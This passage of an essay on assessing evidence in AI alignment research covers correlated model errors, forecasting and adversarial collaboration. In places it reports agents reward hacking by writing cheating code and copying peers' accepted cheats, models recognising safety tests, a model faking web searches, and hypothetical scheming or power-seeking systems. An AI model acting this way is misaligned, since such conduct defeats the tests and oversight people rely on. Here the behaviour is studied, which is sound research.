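The shared element could be a research method, the agents' training data, or a bias common to all the human reviewers. Bowkis and colleagues add that correlations can exist within a group of papers even when no two of them are correlated. For example, if you toss two coins and record whether they match, any two of those three facts are independent, but together they determine the third. The correlations can also change suddenly. If many papers assume that a model can't manipulate its own training, they will all fail at once when a new model learns how.

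### When variety helps less

It is tempting to conclude that more varied evidence is always better. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, proved that it isn't. In their model, an instrument either works perfectly, with probability r, or is useless and says "yes" at random with probability a. A researcher who has one positive report can get a second from the same instrument or from an independent one that is equally likely to work. When both reports concern the same prediction of the hypothesis, the independent instrument gives more support only if

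(1 − a)(1 − r) < 1/2.

In one example, where a and r are both 0.2, two positive reports from a single instrument raise the probability of the hypothesis from 50% to 80%, while positive reports from two instruments raise it to only 77%. This is because a useless instrument would rarely give two positive reports, so the second report is good evidence that the instrument works.

This exception probably matters little for AI safety. A safety test that doesn't work usually misses problems, so its result is "safe" much more than half the time. Whenever a is above one half, the inequality holds and independent tests are better.

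A more relevant result of theirs is that a second positive report from the same instrument, about a different prediction, can make the hypothesis less likely than it was after one. Suppose that an instrument has an even chance of working, and that if it doesn't work, it says "yes" 70% of the time regardless of the truth. Suppose also that each prediction comes true 30% of the time if the hypothesis is correct and 5% of the time if it isn't. Starting from 50%, the first "yes" raises the probability of the hypothesis to 57%, but the second lowers it to 54%. When an instrument keeps confirming things that are rarely true, the most likely explanation is that it confirms everything. An evaluation suite that has never failed a model should prompt the same suspicion.

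Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected that unreliable sources are often biased in one direction rather than random. When he modelled them that way, varied evidence was again better than evidence from one source. But he also found that when sources are partly independent, making them slightly more independent does not always strengthen the case. Philosophers have since published further exceptions to the thesis and further repairs to it. In practice, varied evidence is usually better, but how much better depends on how the sources fail.

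### Models that make the same mistakes

Asking several AI models the same question may not give independent opinions, because different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers that hundreds of models had given to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies.

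*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as models become more capable. The difficulty of the questions explained little of the trend, and using a different architecture may not be enough to reverse it. This is a problem because people will rely more on AI reviewers as models' mistakes become harder for humans to notice. Kim, Garg and colleagues showed that a model grading others without an answer key overrates those less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

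Some of this agreement may only reflect tempting wrong answers, which would fool independent thinkers too. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter comparison that allows for this. Each model answers the same questions five times, and the answers from all the other models provide an estimate of how often a pair would choose the same wrong answer anyway. But even when a tempting answer fully explains the agreement, a second model that falls for the same argument is no use as a check on the first.

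Language models' errors are also correlated in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, versus 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. If n forecasters are equally good and their errors have correlation ρ, averaging them reduces random error as much as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasters would. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are therefore equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1.

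Voting doesn't solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so on about 14% the vote missed a correct answer that some model had given.

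All of these studies used questions with known answers. Nobody can measure how often models make the same mistakes about whether a future system will scheme. Their errors could be less correlated on that question, but this would be surprising because models learn much of what they know about alignment from the same public papers and discussions.

### Mistakes that spread

Agents can also acquire the same fault from each other while they work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed this test, or report that the test was faulty. The only way to pass was to write code that cheated, which the instructions forbade.

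In Vaid's experiments, only 7% of agents running on one OpenAI model cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each teammate's submissions and whether the system had accepted them. A third of these agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Once a teammate's accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The cheating agents each wrote their own code, so a reviewer looking for copied text would not have found any.

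Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. They may have taken the cheat as a demonstration of how to pass, regardless of its label. Warnings from honest agents worked better. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated if nobody objected, 12 did after one warning and 2 did after a second. But when the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

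Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The cheating carried over to a new problem in some experiments but not in others. Among agents that continued to another problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had started with an empty record. The difference almost disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. In the networks, no agent cheated on the second problem.

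The models differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Claude models may not be resistant in general, though, because Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Nobody has shown that dubious interpretations of alignment experiments spread in the same way, but it seems likely, since they don't break any explicit rule.

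These agents lacked the genetic independence that Perrin's contemporaries had. The agents in the August study of ten alignment failures also posted their results to a shared forum, which is a sensible way to search for better methods. But agreement between agents that have read each other's work is weak evidence that the work is right. A developer could let agents collaborate while they search, then have agents that have seen none of the earlier results check the final claim.

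### Making evidence more independent

Using models from different companies makes their errors only slightly more independent. In Kim, Garg and colleagues' larger dataset, sharing a company and an architecture raised agreement on wrong answers by about 14 percentage points, but models that shared neither still agreed far more often than expected by chance. A second model family is worth adding because it costs so little, but a developer shouldn't count it as an independent line of evidence.

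Agreement is stronger evidence when it comes from different methods. A developer could test a model's behaviour, search its internal activations for signs of deception, and examine its training data for anything that might reward deception. These methods have different weaknesses. A model that recognises a behavioural test can behave well during it, but this doesn't change its training data. The methods may still share an underlying assumption, for instance that researchers know what deception would look like in a system more capable than any they have studied.

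Their agreement would also be weaker evidence than Perrin's. His methods could have given any number, while most safety studies have only two possible results, finding a problem or not finding one, and many find none by default. Researchers could look for more specific agreement. For example, one team might estimate from a model's activations how often it will lie in each of 50 situations, while another measures the rates from its behaviour without seeing the estimates. A close match would be hard to explain by chance or by a general tendency to judge models safe.

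Agreement between methods would lose much of its value as evidence if it were used as a training reward. An agent rewarded when two methods agree can adjust either one until they do, and the result will look exactly like consilience. Agreement is therefore better suited to checking research than to guiding it, and it works as a check only if the people or agents applying one method don't know the other's results.

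Bayesian networks could help to combine the evidence, and Bowkis and colleagues note that researchers have already proposed them for safety cases. In these diagrams, each uncertain claim is a point, and arrows show which claims directly affect which others. Each claim has a probability for every combination of the claims that affect it being true or false. In the ten-paper example, the network would include the shared assumption as a point with arrows to all ten papers, and the calculation would give the 9% risk automatically. People can use the network to see which number to argue about, but somebody still has to notice the assumption and estimate the chance that it is false. The answer depends almost entirely on that estimate. If it were 1%, the remaining risk would be about 1%, and if it were 30%, the risk would be about 23%. AI agents might eventually help, and Bowkis and colleagues suggest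 testing how well the agents predict sets of correlated events whose outcomes are known. Debate between AI systems has a similar difficulty when it has to combine correlated answers.

Bowkis and colleagues instead propose compressing a body of research into a few new studies, so that there is less evidence to combine. An agent could also reduce the evidence by picking out the most important existing papers, but people would then have to trust its choice.

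Compressing ten papers into two does not remove the assumption they share. It may even lose a little information, since in the earlier example two papers give a factor of 5 and ten give a factor of 10. But people can read two papers closely enough to notice what both take for granted, which they probably could not do with a thousand. However, the scoring rule depends on how well the new studies predict the old conclusions, so a study that exposed the shared assumption as false would probably score badly. Developers could reduce this problem by also scoring the new studies on how well they predict the results of experiments that nobody has run yet.

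## Prediction as a test of theories and of researchers

A result that nobody has obtained yet can't have influenced anyone's theory or any model's training. Scientists can therefore test a theory by checking whether it implied the result in advance. They can also test the judgment of a person or an AI model by checking how often they predict results correctly across many experiments. Both tests work for many claims about AI systems, but not for the claim that a superhuman system is safe.

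### Predicting a fact and fitting it afterwards

Whewell thought that a theory earns more support by predicting a fact than by accommodating it, that is, by explaining a fact people already knew when they devised the theory. John Stuart Mill disagreed. He thought that successful predictions impress the uninformed but that scientists should give them no special weight, since a theory explains a fact equally well whether people learned the fact before or after devising the theory. One of his examples was the wave theory of light, from which physicists had correctly predicted that two rays of light can meet and produce darkness.

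Mill seems right when two people independently write down the same theory, one before the experiment and one after, because the evidence supports both copies equally. But people usually have to decide how far to trust a theory without knowing everything that went into making it, and they may be able to infer some of that from whether the theory came before or after the experiment.

In 2004 the philosophers Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober explained this in terms of overfitting, which happens when a theory is flexible enough to fit the random noise in its data as well as the real pattern. Suppose ten measurements lie roughly on a straight line. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass through all ten points exactly, but it will probably miss the eleventh badly. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike showed that, under certain assumptions, one can estimate how well a fitted model will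 predict new data:

estimated predictive accuracy = log-likelihood − k

The log-likelihood measures how well the model fits the existing data (higher is better), and k is the number of adjustable parameters. If a line with 2 parameters has a log-likelihood of −20 and a curve with 8 has −16, the curve fits better, but the line has the higher estimated accuracy (−22 versus −24), so it will probably predict better.

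Hitchcock and Sober imagine one scientist who fits a theory to part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, and a second who fits a theory to all of it. If nobody knows anything else about the two theories, the first deserves more trust, because an overfitted theory would probably have predicted badly. If outsiders can see that the second scientist took proper care to avoid overfitting, this advantage disappears, and the second theory may even be better, since it draws on more data.

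Prediction matters most when outsiders can't see how someone arrived at a theory, which is often the case with AI agents. The agents in Miao and colleagues' experiment each fitted 100 statistical models and reported one. A reader could not tell from the report how much the search had shaped the result, but could have tested the chosen model on new data.

### Severe tests

A successful prediction is weak evidence for a theory if it would have come true even if the theory were false. The philosopher Deborah Mayo therefore asks whether a claim has passed a severe test, one it would probably have failed if it were false. In *Severity and Adversarial Collaborations*, she quotes a summary of the idea by Ceci and colleagues, who want scientists to accept a claim only after it survives tests designed to find its flaws.

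Suppose researchers deliberately give some models a hidden objective, and one audit finds it in 95% of those models while another finds it in only 30%. If neither audit finds a hidden objective in a new model, only the first has tested that model severely. The planted-flaw audits that Marks proposes would measure an audit's detection rate, at least for flaws like the planted ones.

Severity also helps with the dispute between Whewell and Mill. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit drifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows. Einstein's general relativity gave the right amount in 1915 and had no number that could be adjusted to fit it, so this old fact was a severe test. But a new prediction may test very little. For example, "The next model will pass most of its honesty tests" follows both from the theory that the model is honest and from the theory that it is scheming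 and can recognise tests.

### Scoring a forecaster

One correct forecast reveals little about the person who made it. Testing a judge takes many forecasts and a fair way to score them. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can expect their best score by reporting the probability they actually believe. A common one is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. If a forecaster believes that the true probability is q but reports p, the expected score is

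q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is smallest when p = q. The more obvious measure, the absolute difference between p and o, is not proper. Someone who believes in a probability of 70% expects an error of 0.42 if they report 70%, but only 0.30 if they report 100%, so this measure rewards exaggeration.

Suppose three people forecast whether three studies will replicate, and only study A does.

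| Forecaster | Study A (replicates) | Study B (fails) | Study C (fails) | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 80% | 60% | 30% | 0.16 |
| Bold | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0.33 |
| Uninformed | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |

The cautious and bold forecasters both favor the correct outcome on studies A and C, but the bold one scores worse than someone who knows nothing.

A good score requires discrimination as well as calibration. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to the things that happen than to the things that don't. If half of all studies replicate, a person who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated but can't help anyone choose which studies to believe. Similarly, an assessor who put the risk from every new AI system at 2% might be well calibrated over many systems and still give no warning about the dangerous ones.

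### Betting on replications

The replication of published findings has been a good test of forecasting in science, because someone eventually runs the experiment. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four projects in which researchers forecast whether 103 findings from the social and behavioural sciences would replicate. They first answered a survey and then traded in a market with tokens that the organisers later converted into money. Each contract paid one token if the finding replicated and nothing if it didn't. Someone who thinks a finding has a 60% chance of replicating expects to gain 0.2 tokens by buying a contract for 0.4. Such purchases raise the price, which is why people read it as the group's estimate of the probability.

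If a price of at least 0.5 counts as predicting success, market prices correctly predicted the outcomes of 75 of the 103 findings (73%). Survey averages correctly predicted 68 (66%), and the difference could easily be chance. Always predicting failure would have been right 51% of the time. The forecasters were too optimistic, expecting just over 60% of the findings to replicate when 49% did. Their predictions of failure were much more reliable than their predictions of success. In the markets, 28 of the 31 findings predicted to fail did fail, but so did about a third of those predicted to replicate. Some of these failures may be errors in the replications, which in two of the projects could miss a real but smaller effect.

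Gordon and colleagues also report that the markets had a significantly lower average error than the surveys, 0.38 against 0.42. But they measured absolute error, which favours extreme forecasts, and market prices were more extreme than survey averages. This may explain part of the difference, so the evidence that markets predict better than surveys is rather weak.

Human experts were also reasonably accurate in SCORE, a programme with 865 researchers that assessed claims from the social and behavioural sciences, according to the Population Association of America's *Collection of Papers Reporting SCORE Outcomes* (2026). Its automated methods did worse. *Innovations in Machine Assessment of Replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that they matched the spread of human judgements moderately well but could not tell replicable claims from the others.

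A public competition to predict replicability, which began in 2025, shows some improvement. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 1 Results Round 2 Opportunity* reports that every team in the first round did better than random numbers but worse than a constant forecast of 50%. *Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports that nearly all the models in the second round beat the constant forecast's Brier score of 0.25. The third round used 41 claims from a different project, on health behaviour. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* suggests that the teams may have relied on the replication rate from earlier rounds, which was about 10 percentage points too high for the new claims. A forecaster that is well calibrated on today's AI systems could similarly err on the next generation by relying on rates that no longer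 apply.

### Predicting experiments on people

Language models have done better at predicting what an experiment will find. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. They asked GPT-4 to answer as people of many different kinds would under each experimental condition, and predicted the effects by comparing the average answers between conditions. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones.

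The version published in *Nature* in 2026 covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human participants. Its predictions were still accurate for experiments that were not yet public when its training data ended, so its accuracy did not come only from memorized results. It also did about as well as pooled experts on a harder collection of 15 very large studies with 606 effects, though its correlation with the results was lower there.

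GPT-4 systematically overestimated the size of the effects. Past results make this easy to correct. If real effects are usually half the predicted size, a researcher can halve the next prediction. Without past results, nobody would know how much to correct the predictions, or even that they needed correcting.

In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues also improved models' predictions by training them on 2.9 million answers from 210 past experiments. The predictions improved even for studies the models had never seen, which is some evidence that forecasting skill carries over to new studies, although these were still social science experiments with measurable answers.

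### Predicting AI research

TasteVal measured how well models choose experiments when they can run them and learn from the results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can predict results without running anything. They took pairs of ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model, and asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for finding relevant papers. The resulting system was right on 77% of 1,585 test pairs, each with at least one idea that appeared after the model's training data ended. Without the extra training, models scored close to 50% under a strict rule that counted an answer as wrong if it changed when the two ideas swapped places.

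Twenty-five experts in language processing judged 45 of the pairs, with five experts on each. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the trained system was right on 29 (64.4%). The system's lead is promising, but with so few pairs, much of it could be luck. When Wen and colleagues instead used the best-performing expert on each topic, chosen after the answers were known, the human score rose to 60%. They also tested the system on 33 pairs from unpublished projects, so nothing could have leaked into its training. It was right on 21, but random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

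Training GPT-4.1 on outcomes alone raised its prediction accuracy from 51% to 77%, while training it to write out its reasoning before answering left its accuracy at 48%. The more accurate version gives its predictions without reasons, so a researcher who doubts one of them has no argument to examine.

*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether models could predict scores, rather than choose between two ideas. Three models proposed and carried out 288 changes to solutions for eight small machine learning problems. Five models then saw each change and predicted the new score. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, had an R² of 0.49, meaning that a straight line relating its predictions to the outcomes accounted for about half the variation in the outcomes. It correctly predicted the direction of the score change for 82%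 of the ideas. Its R² on individual problems ranged from 0.94 for detecting toxic comments to 0.39 for recognising dog breeds.

All five models underestimated large changes. When a change moved the score by two units (a unit being the typical spread of outcomes on that problem), Claude Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2. Even a sensible forecaster does this when information is incomplete, because it hedges towards the middle. But someone choosing between experiments needs to know how large a change turns out to be when the model predicts a certain size. This can be calculated from the published figures, because the slopes of the two best-fitting lines (predictions against outcomes, and outcomes against predictions) multiply to give R². R² is 0.49 and the first slope is 0.61, so the second is about 0.8. In that sense the predicted changes were slightly too large.

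Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the ideas to make the score worse, which probably made outcomes easier to tell apart than in ordinary research, where ideas all aim to improve it. But running each idea only once made the tests harder, since some of the variation that the models failed to predict may have been noise. Even moderate accuracy is useful when ideas are plentiful. Under a simple statistical model, the idea that Claude Opus 5.5 ranks highest has about 70% of the best idea's advantage over an average one.

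Experience seems to matter more than raw ability in predicting experimental results. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) studies "research world models", which predict the result of an experiment from a description of the set-up and the proposed change. Its 2,653 experiments took almost 172,000 hours of computing on advanced chips. Claude Opus 5 predicted how much each change would help, with or without records of earlier experiments. In five research settings, records from the same setting raised the average correlation between the predicted and actual rankings from 0.51 to 0.77. In a separate test on five ways of pretraining language models, records from other settings raised it from 0.63 to 0.73.

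When Wang and colleagues compared 13 models in one of the settings, the weakest model with records did better than the strongest without them, and asking a model to think longer helped little. This fits Kahneman and Klein's account, in which skill comes from practice with feedback. Records from the same setting also reduced the loss from missing the best experiment by 58% when the model had to pick three of sixteen.

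Records can also mislead. An optimiser called Muon had improved several language models, so a simple statistical method predicted that a variant of Muon would improve another, Nanochat. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made it worse. Claude Opus 5 predicted the result almost exactly without any records. All the tests of transfer between settings used language models trained in broadly similar ways, so they are weak evidence about transfer to a very different question.

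### When a prediction becomes the reward

A model that predicts experimental results well could also be used to train another model to propose good experiments. Rewarding proposals based on real results would be most reliable, but Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* that this could take 25,600 experiments and cost over $16 million. They instead had GPT-6 Sol predict the result of each proposed experiment, using records of 100 real ones, and rewarded a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, for proposals with high predicted gains.

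When the records stayed fixed, the predictor got steadily worse at judging the proposals. It correctly ranked 72% of pairs of proposals early in training but only 37% by the end, which is worse than guessing. Training had pushed the smaller model towards ideas that the predictor overrated. For example, one change to Nanochat's optimiser did considerable harm, but the predictor expected it to help. That change's share of the proposals for Nanochat grew from 30% to 79%.

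Lin and colleagues kept the predictor useful by occasionally running the proposals it rated most highly and adding the real results to its records. The share of proposals with the harmful change then fell to 8%, and the predictor still ranked 61% of pairs correctly at the end. After 200 real experiments, including the original 100, the trained model's proposals were better on average than GPT-6 Sol's own. Running randomly chosen proposals worked less well, probably because it often missed the errors that the model was about to learn to exploit.

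This example shows that optimisation pressure can make a good check misleading, and that the remedy works when real results are available. A developer could apply the same remedy to a proposal for reducing sycophancy by running the experiment and measuring the score. The remedy would not work for a judgement that a future system is safe, because nobody can safely collect the real result.

### Training on predictions and trusting the rest

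Bowkis and colleagues consider using prediction less directly, as a training proxy. A training proxy is a task that is easy to score, used in training in the hope that the skill carries over to a task that is hard to score. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. To predict well across many tests, an agent might have to learn what makes models behave honestly or dishonestly, which should also help it design experiments.

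They object that such training is no better than the tests whose results the agent learns to predict. Suppose a model lies in 1% of test conversations and 10% of real ones because it often recognises the tests. A perfect predictor of the test results would give 1%. More training would make the agent more confident in that number without moving its estimate closer to 10%.

Models can recognise many tests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own behaviour at OpenAI and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every type of conventional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. A model may not behave differently when it recognises a test, but an agent trained only on conventional test results would have little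 chance to learn whether the model does.

Using many different tests would help, particularly if some were much more realistic than others. An agent might then learn how a model's behaviour changes when it detects a possible test. But predicting results is still a different skill from designing or interpreting experiments, as suggested by GPT-4.1, which became a good predictor without becoming able to reason its way to the right answer.

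Bowkis and colleagues describe two ways to validate a training proxy. Researchers could learn enough about how skills carry over from the proxy to the true task to predict when this will happen, which would remove the need to score the true task. Or they could find better ways to score the true task, perhaps through scalable oversight, and then check whether the training worked. Both need substantial progress on open problems. The skill must also carry over from training to real use, but Bowkis and colleagues worry less about this because developers can keep training an agent on the work it does after release.

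They also doubt that training on an ever wider range of verifiable tasks will produce good judgement as a side effect. Models have become good at some fuzzy tasks, such as writing, but people can judge writing fairly reliably, so developers could train on those judgements directly. Progress in writing is therefore poor evidence about tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

### Which alignment claims can be tested early

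Some claims about alignment are easy to test by prediction. Others would have to wait until the prediction was no longer useful.

| Claim | When the answer would arrive | Danger in finding out |
|---|---|---|
| A training method will lower a model's sycophancy score | Hours | Very little |
| An auditing tool will find a flaw planted in a model | Days | Very little |
| A new chatbot will mislead users about its tools in 1 of 10,000 conversations | Weeks after release | Some, since real users are exposed |
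| A model will cause a disaster in 1 of 10 million conversations | After many millions of conversations | Severe |
| A superhuman system would seize power if it could | When it has the opportunity | Catastrophic |

Williams and colleagues tested forecasts of how often a new chatbot would misbehave after release. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then counted how often the replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including disallowed content and deceiving the user about tools, and these frequencies were the forecasts. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the data from real use, although they had improved the method after the model's release.

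Across 60 forecasts for three models, the simulation's predicted rates of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.91 with the actual rates on a logarithmic scale. Some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, so any forecast that reflected this would also correlate well. A better comparison is with the assumption that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation did better than this for 11 of the 20 categories of GPT-5.4's behaviour but no better overall. It was more useful when behaviour changed, getting the direction right 84% of the time among categories whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

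The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They trace most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers can probably reduce. They also found that their method would have exposed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it. This is encouraging, but it is one example, and the behaviour is fairly common.

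Outsiders can make such forecasts too. When the researchers started from WildChat, a public collection of older conversations, their average error was a factor of 2.4, compared with about 1.8 when they used OpenAI's private data. If a developer published its forecasts before a release, other people could see how well it understands its own models, even without seeing the conversations.

Rare disasters are much harder to forecast. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has only about a 10% chance of including one. Researchers could oversample risky conversations and then correct for it, but they would have to know which conversations were risky. Researchers can also learn little from old conversations about a new model that can do things its predecessors couldn't. The graders also often relied on the model's written reasoning, so these forecasts could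 become less accurate if future models hide their intentions.

A prediction also cannot help researchers choose between theories that both imply it. Suppose one theory is that the next system is aligned, and another is that it is scheming but will wait for a good opportunity. Both predict good behaviour in tests and in ordinary use, so a thousand correct predictions of good behaviour would not favour either theory. Someone who believed the system was scheming would have to find a consequence that researchers could observe safely, such as a specified difference in its internal activations when it believes nobody is watching. That would be a good test if people who thought the system was aligned expected no such difference.

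### Testing judgement on finished research

Researchers can test an agent's judgement more broadly by giving it solved problems that were not in its training data. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving an agent the notes, code and drafts from a completed project up to some point partway through, and seeing whether it continues the work as well as the human researchers did. They also suggest having non-experts and agents work on such problems together, to find out which ways of dividing and reviewing the work lead to correct results.

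Developers could use finished research to test which training proxies are useful. They could train copies of a model on different proxies, such as predicting the results of honesty tests or the effects of training methods, and then compare the copies' judgement on completed projects. Older models suit this test because more research has appeared since their training data ended. The comparison would give direct evidence of whether skill at predicting experiments carries over to doing research, but only for research that people could finish and evaluate.

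The main difficulty is deciding what counts as the right answer. In 2010, an agent predicting the results of new papers on depression genes could probably have scored well by predicting positive results for the popular candidate genes. It would have learned the field's mistake, and each successful prediction would have made it look more trustworthy. Developers should therefore score agents against large replications or direct measurements where these exist, and include projects that failed or went unpublished.

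Such material takes a lot of work to produce. Human researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each of the unpublished ideas that Wen, Si and colleagues used. The material also loses its value once it enters a model's training data, so a developer would need to keep some projects secret and use them only as a final check.

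## Adversarial collaboration: opponents who agree on a test

Researchers who test their own theory can choose experiments it is likely to pass, often without noticing. In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together and agree on what each result would mean before seeing any results. Other forms of criticism require less of the critic. Peer reviewers usually read finished work and don't have to say what evidence would satisfy them. A red team tries to break a system or an argument but makes no claim of its own that could turn out wrong. Debaters try to persuade a judge and don't have to collect data.

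### The procedure

Adversarial collaborations vary, but most follow roughly these steps:

1. Each side states its claim, then restates the other side's claim in terms the other side accepts.
2. They look for a crux, a question whose answer would change the mind of at least one side.
3. They choose a test and write down which results would count against each claim and which would be inconclusive.
4. A neutral party runs the test and analyses the data.
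5. Both sides publish the results together, including whatever they still disagree about.

When opponents state their claims carefully, they may find that they disagree partly about words or values, and no experiment will settle that part. *Why They Disagree*, a study of arguments about AI risk on a podcast, separates definitional, factual, causal and moral premises to find the actual disagreements. If opponents agree in advance on what the results would mean, each side can insist on a severe test of the other's claim.

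According to *Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (McQueen and Müller, 2026), the first explicit collaboration of this kind seems to have been between Miriam Erez and Gary Latham, whose teams had got markedly different results. Erez had found that people perform better when they help to set their own goals, while Latham had found that it makes little difference. With Edwin Locke as a go-between, they designed new experiments together and published them in 1988. Much of the conflict came from the instructions. Latham's experimenters had explained why an assigned goal was reasonable, while Erez's had simply announced it. Each team would probably have got the same result again if it had repeated its own experiment.

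### Why opponents explain away results

Kahneman gave the method its name without knowing about this earlier work. His lecture *Adversarial Collaboration* describes a disagreement with his wife, Anne Treisman, about the role of attention in a visual effect. He would design an experiment and get her to agree that the result he expected would contradict her theory. When the result came out as he had predicted, she would have a plausible explanation within minutes of why it fitted her theory. When she designed a test of his view, he did the same. He called this sudden cleverness a gain of 15 IQ points.

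He thinks it happens because people normally reason forwards, from a theory to its consequences. Before the test, they would have to think of an extra assumption to reconcile their theory with an unwelcome result, and it is easier to concede provisionally. Once they know the result, they can work backwards from it and find the extra assumption much more easily. They therefore go back on their word in good faith, believing that their only mistake was to accept the test.

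In Kahneman's later protocol, both sides accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each may propose another experiment after seeing the results. An arbiter keeps detailed records because opponents argue about what they predicted. A second experiment helps because anyone who explains away the first result has to turn that explanation into a new prediction.

Kahneman still expected few people to change their minds. All three of his experimental collaborations had messy results, and both sides made wrong predictions in each. He was disappointed at first but came to see this as desirable. Theorists choose experiments that favour their own view without being fully aware of it, and an opponent pushes for the ones they would have avoided. He also thought that outsiders eventually see whether a theorist is improving a theory or merely defending it, even if the theorist never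 does.

This may be enough for a safety assessment, since the person who decides whether to release a system doesn't have to be one of the people who disagree. But a developer with a release planned for next month can't wait years for the difference to become obvious, as psychologists could.

### A test of two theories of consciousness

The best-known adversarial collaboration compared two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself, and its supporters place consciousness mainly towards the back of the brain. According to global neuronal workspace theory, a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts the information widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front, plays a central part in this.

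Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. Leading supporters of both theories co-authored it but took no part in collecting or analysing the data. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The researchers recorded their brain activity with magnetic resonance imaging (120 people), magnetic sensors (102) or electrodes inside the skull (34). They refined their analysis on a third of the participants and then applied it to the rest.

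| Question | Integrated information theory | Workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers detect what a person is seeing? | Best at the back | In the prefrontal cortex too | They could detect the category of image in both, but its orientation mostly only at the back |
| What happens while the experience lasts? | Activity at the back continues throughout | Brief prefrontal bursts when the image appears and disappears | Activity at the back continued, but there was generally no burst when the image disappeared |
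| Which areas act in synchrony? | Areas within the back, throughout | Visual areas that recognise categories, with the prefrontal cortex | No sustained synchrony within the back, but some between frontal and early visual areas |

Each theory got some predictions right and something important wrong, and the researchers did not declare a winner. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* points out that poor sensitivity can't explain the missing burst, because the same prefrontal sites had responded strongly when the image appeared.

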